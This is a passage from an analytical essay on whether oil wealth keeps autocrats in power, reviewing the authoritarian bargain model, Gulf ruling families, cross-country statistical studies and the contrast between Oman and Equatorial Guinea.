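The ruler in the last row might still share wealth out of kindness, pride or concern for his reputation abroad, but the threat of revolt no longer gives him a reason to. A controller of superintelligence could be in the same position if the AI made revolt hopeless. Desai and colleagues do not model how a ruler reaches that position, because they treat his capacity for repression as fixed and leave out the choice between spending on police and spending on welfare. In their data, non-democratic governments with larger military budgets spent more on welfare and allowed fewer rights. Strong armies therefore seem to have taken the place of political rights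 more than of welfare, perhaps because no army had made revolt as costly as the last row assumes.

The table also assumes that revolt would bring the same amount whatever the ruler's wealth, although rebels who capture an oil state capture its income too. Suppose instead that an uprising has an even chance of success, that victory would bring all the rents plus self-government worth 60, and that the cost is still 10:

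- With rents of 15, the ruler must give ½ × (15 + 60) − 10 = 27.5. He can't afford that in money, so he has to concede voice worth at least 12.5.
- With rents of 40, he must give ½ × (40 + 60) − 10 = 40, which takes everything he has.
- With rents of 100, he must give ½ × (100 + 60) − 10 = 70, and he keeps 30.
- With rents of 200, he must give ½ × (200 + 60) − 10 = 120, and he keeps 80.

With rents above 40, the ruler can always avoid giving citizens a say in government. He pays them more as he gets richer, without becoming any kinder, so a large welfare budget is poor evidence of a ruler's character. If his rents were 100 and his security forces cut the chance of a successful uprising to one in twenty, citizens could expect only 8 from a revolt that costs 10, and he could stop paying them altogether.

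The word "bargain" suggests more consent than there is in the model. Nobody negotiates, and citizens can refuse the offer only by revolting. They stay quiet because revolt looks worse, but they may still resent the ruler and badly want the vote.

The model may also overstate what a ruler needs to pay. It treats the population as a single person deciding whether to revolt, but a real protester risks prison personally and would share the gains of success with everyone who stayed at home. A ruler can exploit this by paying only the people best placed to organise.

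Another simplification is that everything happens once. In reality, a ruler who pays this year can stop next year if the danger has passed, and he can withdraw political concessions too. Desai and colleagues note that autocrats often open up politics a little in bad economic times and reverse the change when revenue recovers. Such concessions fall short of real political voice, which would be worth more to citizens than one year's payment because it would help them protect later payments. For the same reason, a ruler who expects to remain strong should be reluctant to grant it.

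### Ruling families

In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb attributes the survival of the Gulf monarchies to the way their ruling families share power internally, not to oil. In what he calls a dynastic monarchy, the ruler's relatives hold the most important government offices, typically including the interior, defence and foreign ministries. By his account, Kuwait's Al Sabah family began this in 1938, before the country first exported oil in 1946, by replacing merchants in the administration with relatives.

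According to Allen McDuffee's review of *All in the Family*, Herb argues that the ruler shares offices with his relatives because they could help him keep his throne, support a rival or depose him. Giving them ministries secures their cooperation, and dividing the posts stops any one prince or faction from growing too strong. A prince who loses the contest for the throne may still get a ministry, so he has something to lose if the monarchy falls. In the other kind of monarchy, the king tries to balance the army, the parliament and the parties against one another, and he falls when he makes a mistake.

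Herb compared eight monarchies that had survived with five that had failed, as another review of *All in the Family* (2001) reports. Sorting them by oil as well as by family rule gives the following picture:

| | Still in power in 1999 | Overthrown |
|---|---|---|
| **Family holds the key offices, oil or gas income** | Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Oman | None |
| **Family does not, oil income** | None | Iraq (1958), Libya (1969), Iran (1979) |
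| **Family does not, little or no oil** | Jordan, Morocco | Egypt (1952), Afghanistan (1973) |

All six dynastic monarchies in the table survived, compared with two of the seven others. Six of the nine monarchies with oil survived, compared with two of the four without. Dynastic rule therefore predicts survival better than oil does, although thirteen countries are too few to settle much. Oil alone does not guarantee survival, since three of the monarchies with oil fell.

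The dynastic monarchies don't show that family rule would work without oil, because all six had oil or gas. Princes need ministries to run and budgets to spend, and according to McDuffee, Herb himself explains how the oil state enabled dynastic monarchy to emerge. The 1938 date in Kuwait is evidence that the practice could start before large oil revenues arrived, but not that it could have lasted sixty years on customs duties and pearls. Ross's results are also consistent with both explanations. When he allowed for everything else that is distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent but did not disappear.

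The two theories also concern different dangers, and a monarchy can need protection from both. Army officers overthrew the kings of Iraq and Libya, and a ruling family can guard well against such a coup by holding the defence ministry. Benefits for the general public are meant to prevent an organised popular movement of the kind that removed the shah.

The rulers' relatives in Herb's account can even be fitted into the authoritarian bargain. They have the best chance of removing the ruler, and the model predicts that such people will get influence as well as money, as princes in the Gulf have. In 1964 senior members of the Saudi royal family forced King Saud to give up the throne to his brother Faisal, so the king could not withdraw their say in government at will. If Herb is right, Mohammed bin Salman has made the Saudi throne less secure by sidelining so many of his relatives, unless he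 has found some other way to make his family harmless.

### Citizens who take the benefits and still make demands

Jessie Moritz objects more directly to the idea that money quiets people. For *Slick operators*, her doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, she spent seven months between June 2013 and February 2014 doing research in the Gulf and among Gulf expatriates in Britain. She did more than 130 interviews about Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, with royals, elected and appointed representatives, development advisers, young entrepreneurs and people who had demonstrated since 2011.

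The demonstrators generally talked about political rights and holding the state to account, or, in Qatar and Oman, about reform as good for the country, rather than explaining their protests by material interests. Government supporters did not mention the benefits as their reason either. They said the rulers were responsive, and most felt they shared an identity with them. Moritz concludes that the distribution of rent was a poor guide to who became politically active.

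People's stated motives are only partial evidence, however. Few loyalists would tell an interviewer that the government had bought them, and a protester who is angry about his salary may prefer to talk about justice. It is also hard to learn from activists why most people are not activists. The bargain is supposed to keep the majority from revolting, and it could do so even while a minority protests on principle.

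Moritz's cases are compatible with a weaker version of the theory. In Qatar, which has far more rent per national than Bahrain, she found people pressing for reform rather than forming an opposition. Bahrain had a mass uprising in 2011. But its ruling family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia, so the difference may have more to do with religion and exclusion than with money, and three countries are too few to separate the two explanations. Moritz considers rentierism critical for understanding the Gulf states, though not necessarily the dominant factor. She thinks oil and gas give these governments an exceptional capacity to meet citizens' material demands, which is a much more modest claim than that they can make political demands go away.

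Her study of Oman's economic development between 1990 and 2014 also suggests that spending can backfire. She found that the government's use of its rents had unintentionally given nationals a sense of inequality, which fed popular dissatisfaction. This cannot happen in the bargain model, where every citizen gets the same share. In a real country, people can see what their neighbours received and blame the ruler who decides who gets what.

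## Does oil wealth really keep autocrats in power?

Ross's five mechanisms show how oil could protect an autocrat, but not how often it does. Political scientists have argued for 25 years about the political resource curse, the claim that oil wealth makes autocracies last longer and democracy less likely.

Studies of whether oil keeps autocrats in power disagree partly because they measure different things. Some measure how long rulers last, some count transitions to democracy, and some track small changes on scales of democracy. An autocrat can fall without autocracy ending. The oil monarchies of Iraq, Libya and Iran all fell, but none of the three countries became a democracy. Their falls count in a study of how long rulers last, but not in a study of transitions to democracy.

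### Comparing countries

Ross began the statistical debate in 2001 with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Using regression to allow for other differences between states, he found that those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exporters of other minerals were also less democratic, but exporters of other commodities were not. This fits an explanation based on rent, because a mine, like an oil well, can earn a government a lot of money with few workers, while farming spreads income among many people.

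A comparison like this can mislead in two ways. Norway and Saudi Arabia differ in much more than their governments and their oil. If something in a country's history made it both autocratic and dependent on oil, the regression would wrongly attribute the autocracy to oil. Autocracy may also cause oil dependence. A predatory government drives away businesses that can leave, and since an oilfield can't, oil ends up as most of what the country exports.

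### Comparing each country with its own past

In a 2011 article, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid these problems by asking whether each country became less democratic as its resource income grew. Kuwait's location and religion stay the same whether oil is expensive or cheap, so they can't explain why its politics change from one decade to another.

Haber and Menaldo assembled data from 1800 to 2006. They first graphed the data for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight, democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher, as the resource curse theory predicts. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They then ran regressions on as many as 163 countries, found that more oil income went with slightly more democracy, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

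Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross obtained the data and reran the analysis. Their first objection, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), was that the graphs lacked a control group. Most oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil moved further and faster. The graphs, which took up much of the 2011 article, therefore don't show that oil is harmless to democracy. The objection is less damaging to the regressions, which allowed for worldwide changes from year to year.

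Their second objection was that Haber and Menaldo had assumed that oil had the same effect for two centuries. In 1918, Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars). Four countries did so in 1949 and 49 in 2006. Even where there was oil, the government usually didn't get most of the rent. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies controlled most of the oil trade outside the West and kept much of the profit. Governments then rewrote the contracts or seized the companies' assets, and the seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The theory of the rentier state is about governments that receive rent, so data from before the 1970s are of little use for testing it.

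### A change around 1980

If they were right, oil should have made little difference before the takeovers and a large one afterwards. The simplest test is to count how often autocracies became democracies:

| Yearly chance of a move to democracy | Oil income below $100 per person | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

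Until 1980 oil made no detectable difference. After 1980, states below the $100 line became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, and at the $500 line the rate was nearly five times as high. The rest of the world had started to democratise, while the oil states mostly had not. At least at the lower threshold, the oil states were not much more resistant to democracy than before.

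Over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, an autocracy with a constant yearly rate of 3.70 per cent had a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy at some point (1 − (1 − 0.037)²²). At 1.56 per cent the chance was 29 per cent, and at 0.74 per cent it was 15 per cent. The last figure rests on very few events. If there were about 20 autocracies above the $500 line at any time, a rate of 0.74 per cent means roughly three moves to democracy in the whole period. Two more would have raised the rate to about 1.2 per cent, still only a third of the rate among the other states.

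These counts don't allow for other differences between countries, so Andersen and Ross also returned to Haber and Menaldo's own regression and let the effect of oil change after 1980. Democracy is scored from 0 to 100, and oil income is in thousands of dollars per person. Leaving out the other terms, their estimate was

change in score this year = −0.087 × last year's score + 0.048 × last year's oil income − 0.147 × last year's oil income (after 1980 only)

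Before 1980, an extra $1,000 of oil income went with a score 0.048 points higher a year. After 1980 the effect fell by 0.147 to −0.099, so the same $1,000 lowered the score by about a tenth of a point a year. There is clear evidence that the effect of oil changed, but the −0.099 estimate is too imprecise to show that oil had become harmful overall. The negative effect was statistically significant only when the change was dated to 1982 or later. It was strongest with a 1984 date, at −0.292 a year, and larger still when oil was given five years to affect politics instead of one.

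The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the date chosen. In a related model, Andersen and Ross considered a rise in oil income of $2,618 per person, one standard deviation in their data. Over five years, it lowered the democracy score by 1 point if the change came in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. The average score was about 46, so even the larger figure is modest. Treisman (2010), in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, also concluded that in countries with an established oil industry, large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the type of government. Andersen and Ross think their own model understates the effect because it averages autocracies with democracies, and they expect oil to matter only in autocracies.

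Andersen and Ross left the date open because governments took control of their oil over five or ten years, and no reliable record existed of when each one did so. Without those dates, they could not test directly whether the takeovers caused the change, and they say that they cannot prove it. Herb (2017) notes in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that Haber and Menaldo had tried leaving out the years before 1973. Their failure to find a curse that way may contradict the later finding less than it seems to, since Andersen and Ross could not detect a change before 1976 either.

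Geography is a more serious worry. Eleven countries earned at least $500 per person from oil in 1970 and remained large producers, and eight of them were Arab states. Anything else that kept the Arab world autocratic after 1980 could therefore look like an effect of oil. The regressions include a measure of how democratic each country's region is, which should account for part of this. Andersen and Ross also compared oil states with neighbours that did not rely on oil or other resources. Oil's effect on democracy after 1980 was negative in all four versions of this test and statistically significant in three. Region alone therefore probably doesn't explain their result, although a control for regional democracy can't account for everything peculiar to a handful of small monarchies.

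### Oil discoveries

Oil production depends partly on politics, because a government can decide how much to pump and foreign companies can decide whether a country is safe to invest in. Some researchers therefore prefer to study oil discoveries, because their size, at least, depends mainly on geology and has little to do with who is in power.

In 2011, Kevin Tsui found that larger oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in autocracies but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic, according to Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019). The effect was greater where the oil was of high quality and cheap to find and extract, as one would expect if rent is responsible.

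Tsui's method gives an average for all countries. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti instead estimated the effect separately for each country they studied, using the synthetic control method. They compared each country with a weighted mixture of countries that had no comparable oil event, chosen to resemble the real country in the years beforehand. Cameroon's mixture was 37 per cent Nepal, 30 per cent Paraguay and 16 per cent Tanzania, with small amounts of Benin, Uruguay and Niger. If Cameroon and its mixture had similar democracy scores until 1977 and different ones later, the method attributes the gap to what happened to Cameroon's oil. To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis for each comparison country as if it had experienced the same event, and counted how often an equally large gap appeared.

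Their event was the peak of discoveries, the year after which the rate of new finds began to fall. The results for the 12 countries with a usable twin were mixed:

- Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Sudan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan ended up less democratic than their twins.
- Brazil fell behind for about ten years and then caught up.
- Mexico and Tunisia showed no clear pattern.
- Colombia and India, the only two with high democracy scores beforehand, were not affected.
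- Gabon did better than its twin, but only after strikes and demonstrations in 1990 had forced reforms that had little to do with oil.

In some of the six countries, the gap mattered a great deal. On a scale from −10 to +10, Cameroon scored −4, while its twin scored 6, high enough to count as a democracy. The loss was small in Kazakhstan because its twin also stayed autocratic.

Some of these comparisons are hard to believe. Vietnam's discoveries peaked in 1975, the year the communist north won the war and took over the south. Its twin was more than a third Bulgaria and about an eighth Portugal, both of which became democracies for reasons that had nothing to do with Vietnam. Vietnam would very probably have remained a one-party state without oil. The peak is also an odd moment to choose. Masi and Ricciuti reason that rulers who expect their resources to dwindle shut rivals out of what is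 left, whereas the usual argument is that growing revenue makes rulers secure. The sample includes no Gulf monarchies, which limits what we can learn from it about rulers who share their wealth but also means that the six negative results don't depend on the Gulf.

Sambit Bhattacharyya and Michael Keller studied individual rulers rather than systems of government. They matched 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010 with 740 discoveries of giant oil and gas fields, each holding at least 500 million barrels. According to the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* (2020), oil discoveries lowered a leader's risk of losing office in autocracies and weak democracies but not in strong democracies. The risk fell almost twice as much for wholly unaccountable rulers as for elected leaders with autocratic tendencies.

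The protection began only 11 to 20 years after the discovery. Oil therefore seems to help a ruler once the money arrives, while the prospect of it does little. This agrees with the argument that oil mattered politically only once governments collected the rent. The ruler who benefits may therefore be a successor to the one in office at the time of the discovery.

The study also supports two of the mechanisms on Ross's list, since military spending rose and the tax burden on the public fell after oil discoveries. Giant discoveries of other minerals also helped leaders stay in office, and did so sooner, but without either of these changes. A leader's longer tenure does not show that oil prolongs autocracy, because without oil another autocrat might have taken over.

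### States that may exist because of oil

All these comparisons include only countries that exist. David Waldner and Benjamin Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) that this is a mistake if oil helped determine which countries exist, and they use the Arabian Peninsula as their example.

The region's history makes the idea plausible. A century ago the peninsula contained many small monarchies that have since vanished. Ibn Saud conquered the kingdom of the Hejaz in the 1920s and later made it part of Saudi Arabia. The sultanates around Aden disappeared in 1967, when revolutionaries took power in what became South Yemen. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar survived, and all three had oil. If neighbours tended to absorb small monarchies without oil, the data are missing the cases that would have shown autocracy lasting without it.

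An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that oil has no effect on democracy at all. There are 20 small monarchies, which never democratise, and 40 other autocracies, half of which do. Half of each group has oil. Then nine of the ten monarchies without oil are annexed by larger neighbours:

| | With oil | Without oil |
|---|---|---|
| Small monarchies (none democratise) | 10 | 10 |
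| Other autocracies (half democratise) | 20 | 20 |
| Share that democratise if every state survives | 10 of 30 (33%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Share that democratise once nine monarchies are gone | 10 of 30 (33%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |

A researcher who sees only the last row would conclude that oil holds democracy back, even though the example assumes it has no effect. Nearly all the surviving small monarchies have oil, so the researcher would mistake the effect of monarchy for an effect of oil. Comparing each country with its own past does not solve this, because the missing monarchies would have stayed autocratic while others democratised, slowing the average progress of the states without oil.

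The article's abstract describes the likely result as false positives. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse*, a summary for political science students, reports that the usual link between oil and autocratic survival disappears entirely after the correction. In a later short book, Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that a set of historical events in the Middle East and North Africa has been mistaken for a worldwide curse.

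This is a strong objection to using the Gulf monarchies as evidence, but it probably can't explain everything. Waldner and Smith acknowledge that the size of such a bias always depends on a particular account of causes, and theirs requires oil to have been important in keeping the small monarchies independent. Other things helped too, such as British protection, which Kuwait's ruler accepted in 1899, decades before anyone found oil there. The argument also hardly applies to Algeria, Cameroon or the Republic of Congo, whose borders don't exist because of oil. And it doesn't easily explain why the gap between oil states and others opened up around 1980, since the small Gulf states were all independent by 1971.

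### Is there a single effect to find?

Michael Herb, whose work on ruling families appeared in the previous section, thinks it is a mistake to study oil's effect with a regression on all countries. Such a regression estimates the average effect, which he thinks means little because oil works through many channels whose strength, and even direction, depends on the country. Oil can pay for police and patronage, but also for schools and a large middle class that may demand democracy. It can also weaken landlords who oppose democracy.

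Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in a Columbia University journal. The rich often resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. A government with oil can pay for social programmes without taxing the rich, so democracy threatens them less. Latin America is unusually unequal, which may be why the fear of taxation mattered so much there.

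The amount of oil income per person also matters. Herb argues that $300 a year and $30,000 a year affect a country in different ways, not just to different degrees. His example is the division of the Gulf's workforce into nationals with state jobs and foreigners in private ones, which he attributes to extreme oil wealth. He considers this division central to Gulf politics, yet studies of the resource curse hardly mention it. A regression that includes Nigeria and Qatar can't detect it, because nothing similar happens in Nigeria.

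The best evidence for his position comes from a study by Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave, who built a synthetic comparison case for each of seven countries that came to depend on oil after the 1973 price shock. Algeria followed the pattern the oil curse predicts. Ecuador and Nigeria fit it less well, and Liou and Musgrave concluded that countries in similar positions had reacted differently to the same shock.

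Herb recommends careful case studies instead, and they are surely the right way to explain why Kuwait has had a more assertive parliament than the Emirates. But finding out how often oil prolongs autocracy requires counting cases, including the ones where nothing happened. Herb also concedes that regressions might give unclear results even if oil worked the same way everywhere, because there are fewer than 200 countries, they influence one another, and nobody can assign oil to them at random.

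### Prolonging autocracy and creating it

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) argue in *The Political Resource Curse* that resource curse theory predicts only that oil helps existing autocracies survive, not that it turns democracies into autocracies. An autocrat can use oil money in the ways Ross listed, but a ruler can't spend it so freely where voters can already dismiss him and a parliament controls the budget.

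The usual scales of democracy are poorly suited to testing whether oil keeps autocrats in power. If oil stops an autocracy from becoming a democracy, the country's score may stay the same for decades, and a dictator who allows a few opposition newspapers may gain points without risking his hold on power. Wiens and colleagues therefore classified each country in each year as either a democracy or an autocracy, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They then estimated how resource income affected a country's chance of being a democracy in a given year, separately for countries that had been autocracies the year before and those that had been democracies.

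Greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democracies the following year. The effect accumulated, because a country that did not democratize one year began the next as an autocracy. Dependence on resources made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived.

They measured dependence by resource income as a share of the economy, because their argument depends on how far a ruler can do without taxpayers' money. The best measure would be the share of government revenue that comes from resources, but it was available for only 19 countries. Where they could compare the two, the correlation between that share and oil's share of the economy was 0.72. The substitute is reasonable, though Herb would object that it measures poverty as much as rent.

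The other limit is the small number of events. In two centuries of data there were 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction, and most of them must have happened in countries with little oil. That is enough to detect a large effect on autocracies, but it is weak evidence that oil never undermines a democracy, since very few democracies with a great deal of oil have collapsed or come close to it.

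There is strong evidence that oil has prolonged autocracy since the 1970s. Counts of transitions, regressions that compare countries with their own past, and studies of oil discoveries all support this conclusion, and they have different weaknesses. The Gulf monarchies could distort some of the results, but the evidence from African autocracies doesn't depend on them. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

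The case that oil creates autocracy is much weaker. The Gulf's ruling families mostly held power before the oil companies arrived, and studies of democracies generally find no tendency for oil to bring them down. The best argument that oil does create autocracy comes from Waldner and Smith, though they are critics of the resource curse theory. If they are right that oil kept small monarchies from being absorbed by their neighbours, then a few ruling families owe oil both their protection from their subjects and the survival of the countries they rule.

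## Why do some oil-rich autocrats share widely and others plunder?

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per head in natural resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor around 1970, and each was ruled for decades by one autocrat, Sultan Qaboos in Oman from 1970 and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea from 1979. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Obiang's small entourage kept the oil wealth, and most of the population remained extremely poor.

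Oman and Equatorial Guinea are less evenly matched than their rent figures suggest. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the mid-1990s, nearly thirty years after Oman's first exports, so Obiang had little to share for much of the period. Both countries also cut deaths by about 150 per thousand, which was 94 per cent of Oman's starting rate and 59 per cent of Equatorial Guinea's. The mortality figures are also labelled differently. Infant mortality normally covers the first year of life and child mortality the first five, so if the labels are right, the gap between the two countries is wider than it looks. The 2010 figure is the most damaging to Obiang, because more than one child in ten was still dying after he had received oil money for about 15 years.

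### Threats from the population

Eibl and Hertog assume that an oil ruler would rather keep the money. Foreigners buy his oil, so he gains little from a healthy and educated workforce, and educated citizens may organise against him. They argue that he will share widely if an organised mass movement looks able to overthrow him and he thinks better living conditions would win over its supporters. A ruler without oil may want to do the same, but he has to tax his allies or spend less on soldiers to pay for it.

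In their view, only a mass threat from people who want to take over the central government has this effect. Riots die down. A general who plots a coup wants money or office for himself, which the ruler can give him privately. A new hospital doesn't satisfy separatists, who want to govern their own region, so governments usually send the army and sometimes withdraw services as punishment.

Hanson's *Loyalty and Acquiescence* (2013) similarly distinguishes rivals from the public. Rivals inside the elite want posts, contracts and protection for their wealth, so buying them off tends to increase inequality. Governments calm the wider population with subsidies, public services or land reform, which tend to reduce it. Inequality varies widely among autocracies. In 2005 the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 18.6 to 66.6 across 61 countries that had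 mostly been dictatorships since 1960.

### How Oman came to share its oil

Oman's first oil ruler was Said bin Taimur, Qaboos's father. He was obsessed with avoiding debt and stalled most of the few health and education projects he had begun. In 1968 he gave 75 per cent of the budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He considered schools dangerous and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Britain protected Oman and advised him.

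Rebels in Dhofar, Oman's southern region, had taken up arms in 1965. Their main grievance was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and its neighbours became richer. The revolt was regional until 1968, when its leaders openly adopted Marxism and set out to liberate the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. A second, more urban group appeared in 1969 and recruited discontented young Omanis in the rest of the country. When it attacked the armed forces there in 1970, British diplomats and local notables feared that the regime was about to fall. That July, Qaboos and his British backers removed Said.

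Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies within days of taking power. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, from 20.6 million to 46 million rials, and rose by another 70 per cent in 1972. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics grew from 13 to 29. The money did not come from the army. In 1975 Qaboos spent over 500 million rials, 45 per cent of it on defence and security. The armed forces alone received nearly three times what the whole state had spent two years before. Dhofaris began to return to the sultan's side as early as 1970, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

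Eibl and Hertog take Qaboos's motives from confidential British reports. According to a 1971 record, Qaboos fully realised that the sultanate's stability depended on developing it as fast as was reasonable. The diplomats may have misread him, but they had little reason to flatter him in private, and they had criticised his father freely.

The rebellion did not make Said generous. He had oil income and faced the same rebels for five years, and he still refused to build schools. The threat changed policy because other people stood to lose if he fell, and they could replace him. If nobody can remove a ruler, as might be true of a controller of superintelligence, a threat can change policy only by changing his mind.

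### Evidence from other countries

Eibl and Hertog got their idea from Oman, so they couldn't also use Oman to test it. They couldn't test it on the other Gulf monarchies either, because all of them eventually faced hostile movements, leaving no unthreatened one for comparison. They instead used data on countries around the world since 1950.

Eibl and Hertog measured threat using Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts score countries' politics. The project rates movements that want to change the political system on a scale from 0 to 4. Eibl and Hertog counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, meaning a substantial threat to the regime, and as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil rent per person. They measured benefits by secondary and primary school enrolment and by two expert scores, also from 0 to 4, for how equally people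 can get decent basic schooling and health care.

They estimated what would have happened without the threat by a more general form of synthetic control, the method that Masi and Ricciuti used for oil discoveries. It treats a country's result in any year as a sum:

outcome = effect of the threat + measured traits of the country + shared trends × the country's sensitivity to them + chance

*From Rents to Welfare* worked out the shared trends from countries without a threat. It then used at least ten years of each threatened country's record from before the threat to estimate how closely that country followed each trend. This gave a projection of the country's schooling and health care in later years, and the paper took the gap between the projection and the real figures as the effect. The table shows the average gap over the 15 years after the threat began. An asterisk marks estimates that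 were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Oil-rich, movement wants to take over the state | Oil-rich, separatist movement | Oil-poor, movement wants to take over the state | Oil-poor, separatist movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Better | Unclear | Unclear | If anything, worse |
| **Equal access to health care (0–4)** | +0.25 | +0.06* | −0.01* | +0.05* |
| **Equal access to schooling (0–4)** | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09* | −0.12 |
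| **Primary enrolment (percentage points)** | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 | +11.5 |
| **Secondary enrolment (percentage points)** | +15.0 | +0.4* | −0.5* | −5.5 |
| **Threatened countries, depending on the measure** | 7 to 16 | 3 to 5 | 8 to 16 | 4 to 7 |

Only the oil-rich states that faced an attempt to take over the government improved on every measure. The 15-point gain in secondary enrolment is large and is the most convincing result, because secondary schools are expensive and foreign donors have funded them only inconsistently. The gains in equal access are much smaller, about 6 per cent of the scale.

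The evidence for a difference between types of threat is weaker. Schooling became more equal in oil states with separatists than in those with movements seeking power in the capital, but that finding is based on only five countries. The largest rise in primary enrolment was in poor states with separatists, where the theory predicts no improvement. Eibl and Hertog distrust the primary school data, partly because many countries were already close to full enrolment.

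The comparison group consisted of up to 132 countries without a threat, most of which can't have been rich in oil. The estimates therefore show that threatened oil states did better than expected, but not necessarily better than oil states without a threat. A second test came closer to that comparison by letting oil income vary instead of splitting countries into two groups. In it, threats of takeover improved secondary enrolment and access to schooling and health care only where oil rents were high.

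The main results survived when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, and when they kept only the first threatened country in each region, in case its neighbours had copied it. The results held for left-wing movements but not for the mixed group of religious and far-right ones, which was too small to say much about. The pattern makes sense if rulers share wealth in response to demands for it. It also means much of the evidence may come from the Cold War, when Marxist movements with foreign backers were common.

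A bigger difficulty is that threats don't arise at random. A ruler who neglects his people may provoke a movement, and the welfare that follows may partly be a recovery from unusual neglect. Eibl and Hertog checked that threatened countries had not been on a different path beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely. They could not test whether unthreatened oil rulers give less than rulers without oil, so their claim that plunder is the norm remains an assumption. They also did not measure state jobs, housing and cheap fuel, the benefits Gulf governments spend most on.

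### Why plunder can last

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) explain how a ruler who robs everyone can stay in power despite the many enemies he is likely to make. Citizens can remove him only if they cooperate, and he can prevent that by punishing whoever moves first and rewarding those who refuse to join.

Suppose farmers and miners each produce 100 a year and the ruler takes 60 from each. Together they could overthrow him and keep everything they produce. If the farmers propose a revolt, he seizes all of their 100, stops taxing the miners for the year and pays them 10. The miners then have 110 if they stay loyal and 100 if they join, so they stay loyal. If the miners propose it, he does the same in reverse. Both groups know this in advance, so neither proposes a revolt. Both go on paying 60, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

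This strategy depends on the miners caring more about this year than about the taxes that will return later, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that short-sighted opponents make plunder more likely. Oil and foreign aid also make it more likely, because they give the ruler more to bribe with. Oil can therefore protect him even if ordinary people receive none of it.

Equatorial Guinea fits this account. Obiang's known enemies have included mercenaries who plotted to overthrow him in 2004 and a separatist movement on the island of Bioko. He could deal with both through guards, prisons and private favours, and neither had the kind of following that Eibl and Hertog think leads rulers to provide welfare. In Oman, bribing one group against another was not enough, because the rebels had recruited across the country around a shared programme. The model of plunder describes what a ruler can do while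 his subjects are divided, which is compatible with him changing course once a movement has united them.

But Equatorial Guinea may have lacked a mass movement because of its rulers' earlier violence. In the 1970s Francisco Macías Nguema, Obiang's uncle and predecessor, killed or drove abroad a large part of the population, including most of the educated. Eibl and Hertog's theory may therefore explain why rulers share once a movement exists, while leaving open whether repression could have prevented it.

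Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, contradict Eibl and Hertog more directly. They argue that a ruler who fears revolution can either appease people with more public goods or suppress the ones that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. In their tests, rulers with oil or aid income tended to suppress these goods, while rulers without it tended to appease people. On this view, the Dhofar rebellion should have made Oman's government harsher and less generous.

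Part of the conflict comes from what counts as a public good. Qaboos built clinics and roads, which are of little use to a conspirator, but he did not allow a free press or opposition parties. A ruler can expand one kind of public good and restrict the other. Schools are harder to classify. Said feared them for the reason Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would give, but Qaboos expanded schooling anyway and stayed in power. One explanation is that state schools can also teach obedience, as some recent research suggests.

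Rulers may also avoid sharing only a little of the wealth because it is dangerous. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small part can trigger it. A small payment might do little to satisfy people yet give some of them the means to fight. If so, a ruler who isn't prepared to share a lot may be safer sharing nothing.

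### Is there a simpler explanation?

Rent per head can't explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea turned out so differently. Nor can it explain why Said spent almost nothing on health and schools in Oman when he had oil money. Eibl observes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that all the Gulf regimes with plenty of oil and little labour have built generous welfare systems, while more populous countries vary. But a lot of oil and few people aren't enough to produce generous welfare, because Equatorial Guinea had both and its ruler kept the money.

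Rent does determine how much a willing ruler can do. Qaboos's budget grew more than tenfold between 1971 and 1975, mostly because the price of oil rose sharply after 1973. The rebels helped put a willing sultan on the throne, but he needed oil money to build hospitals.

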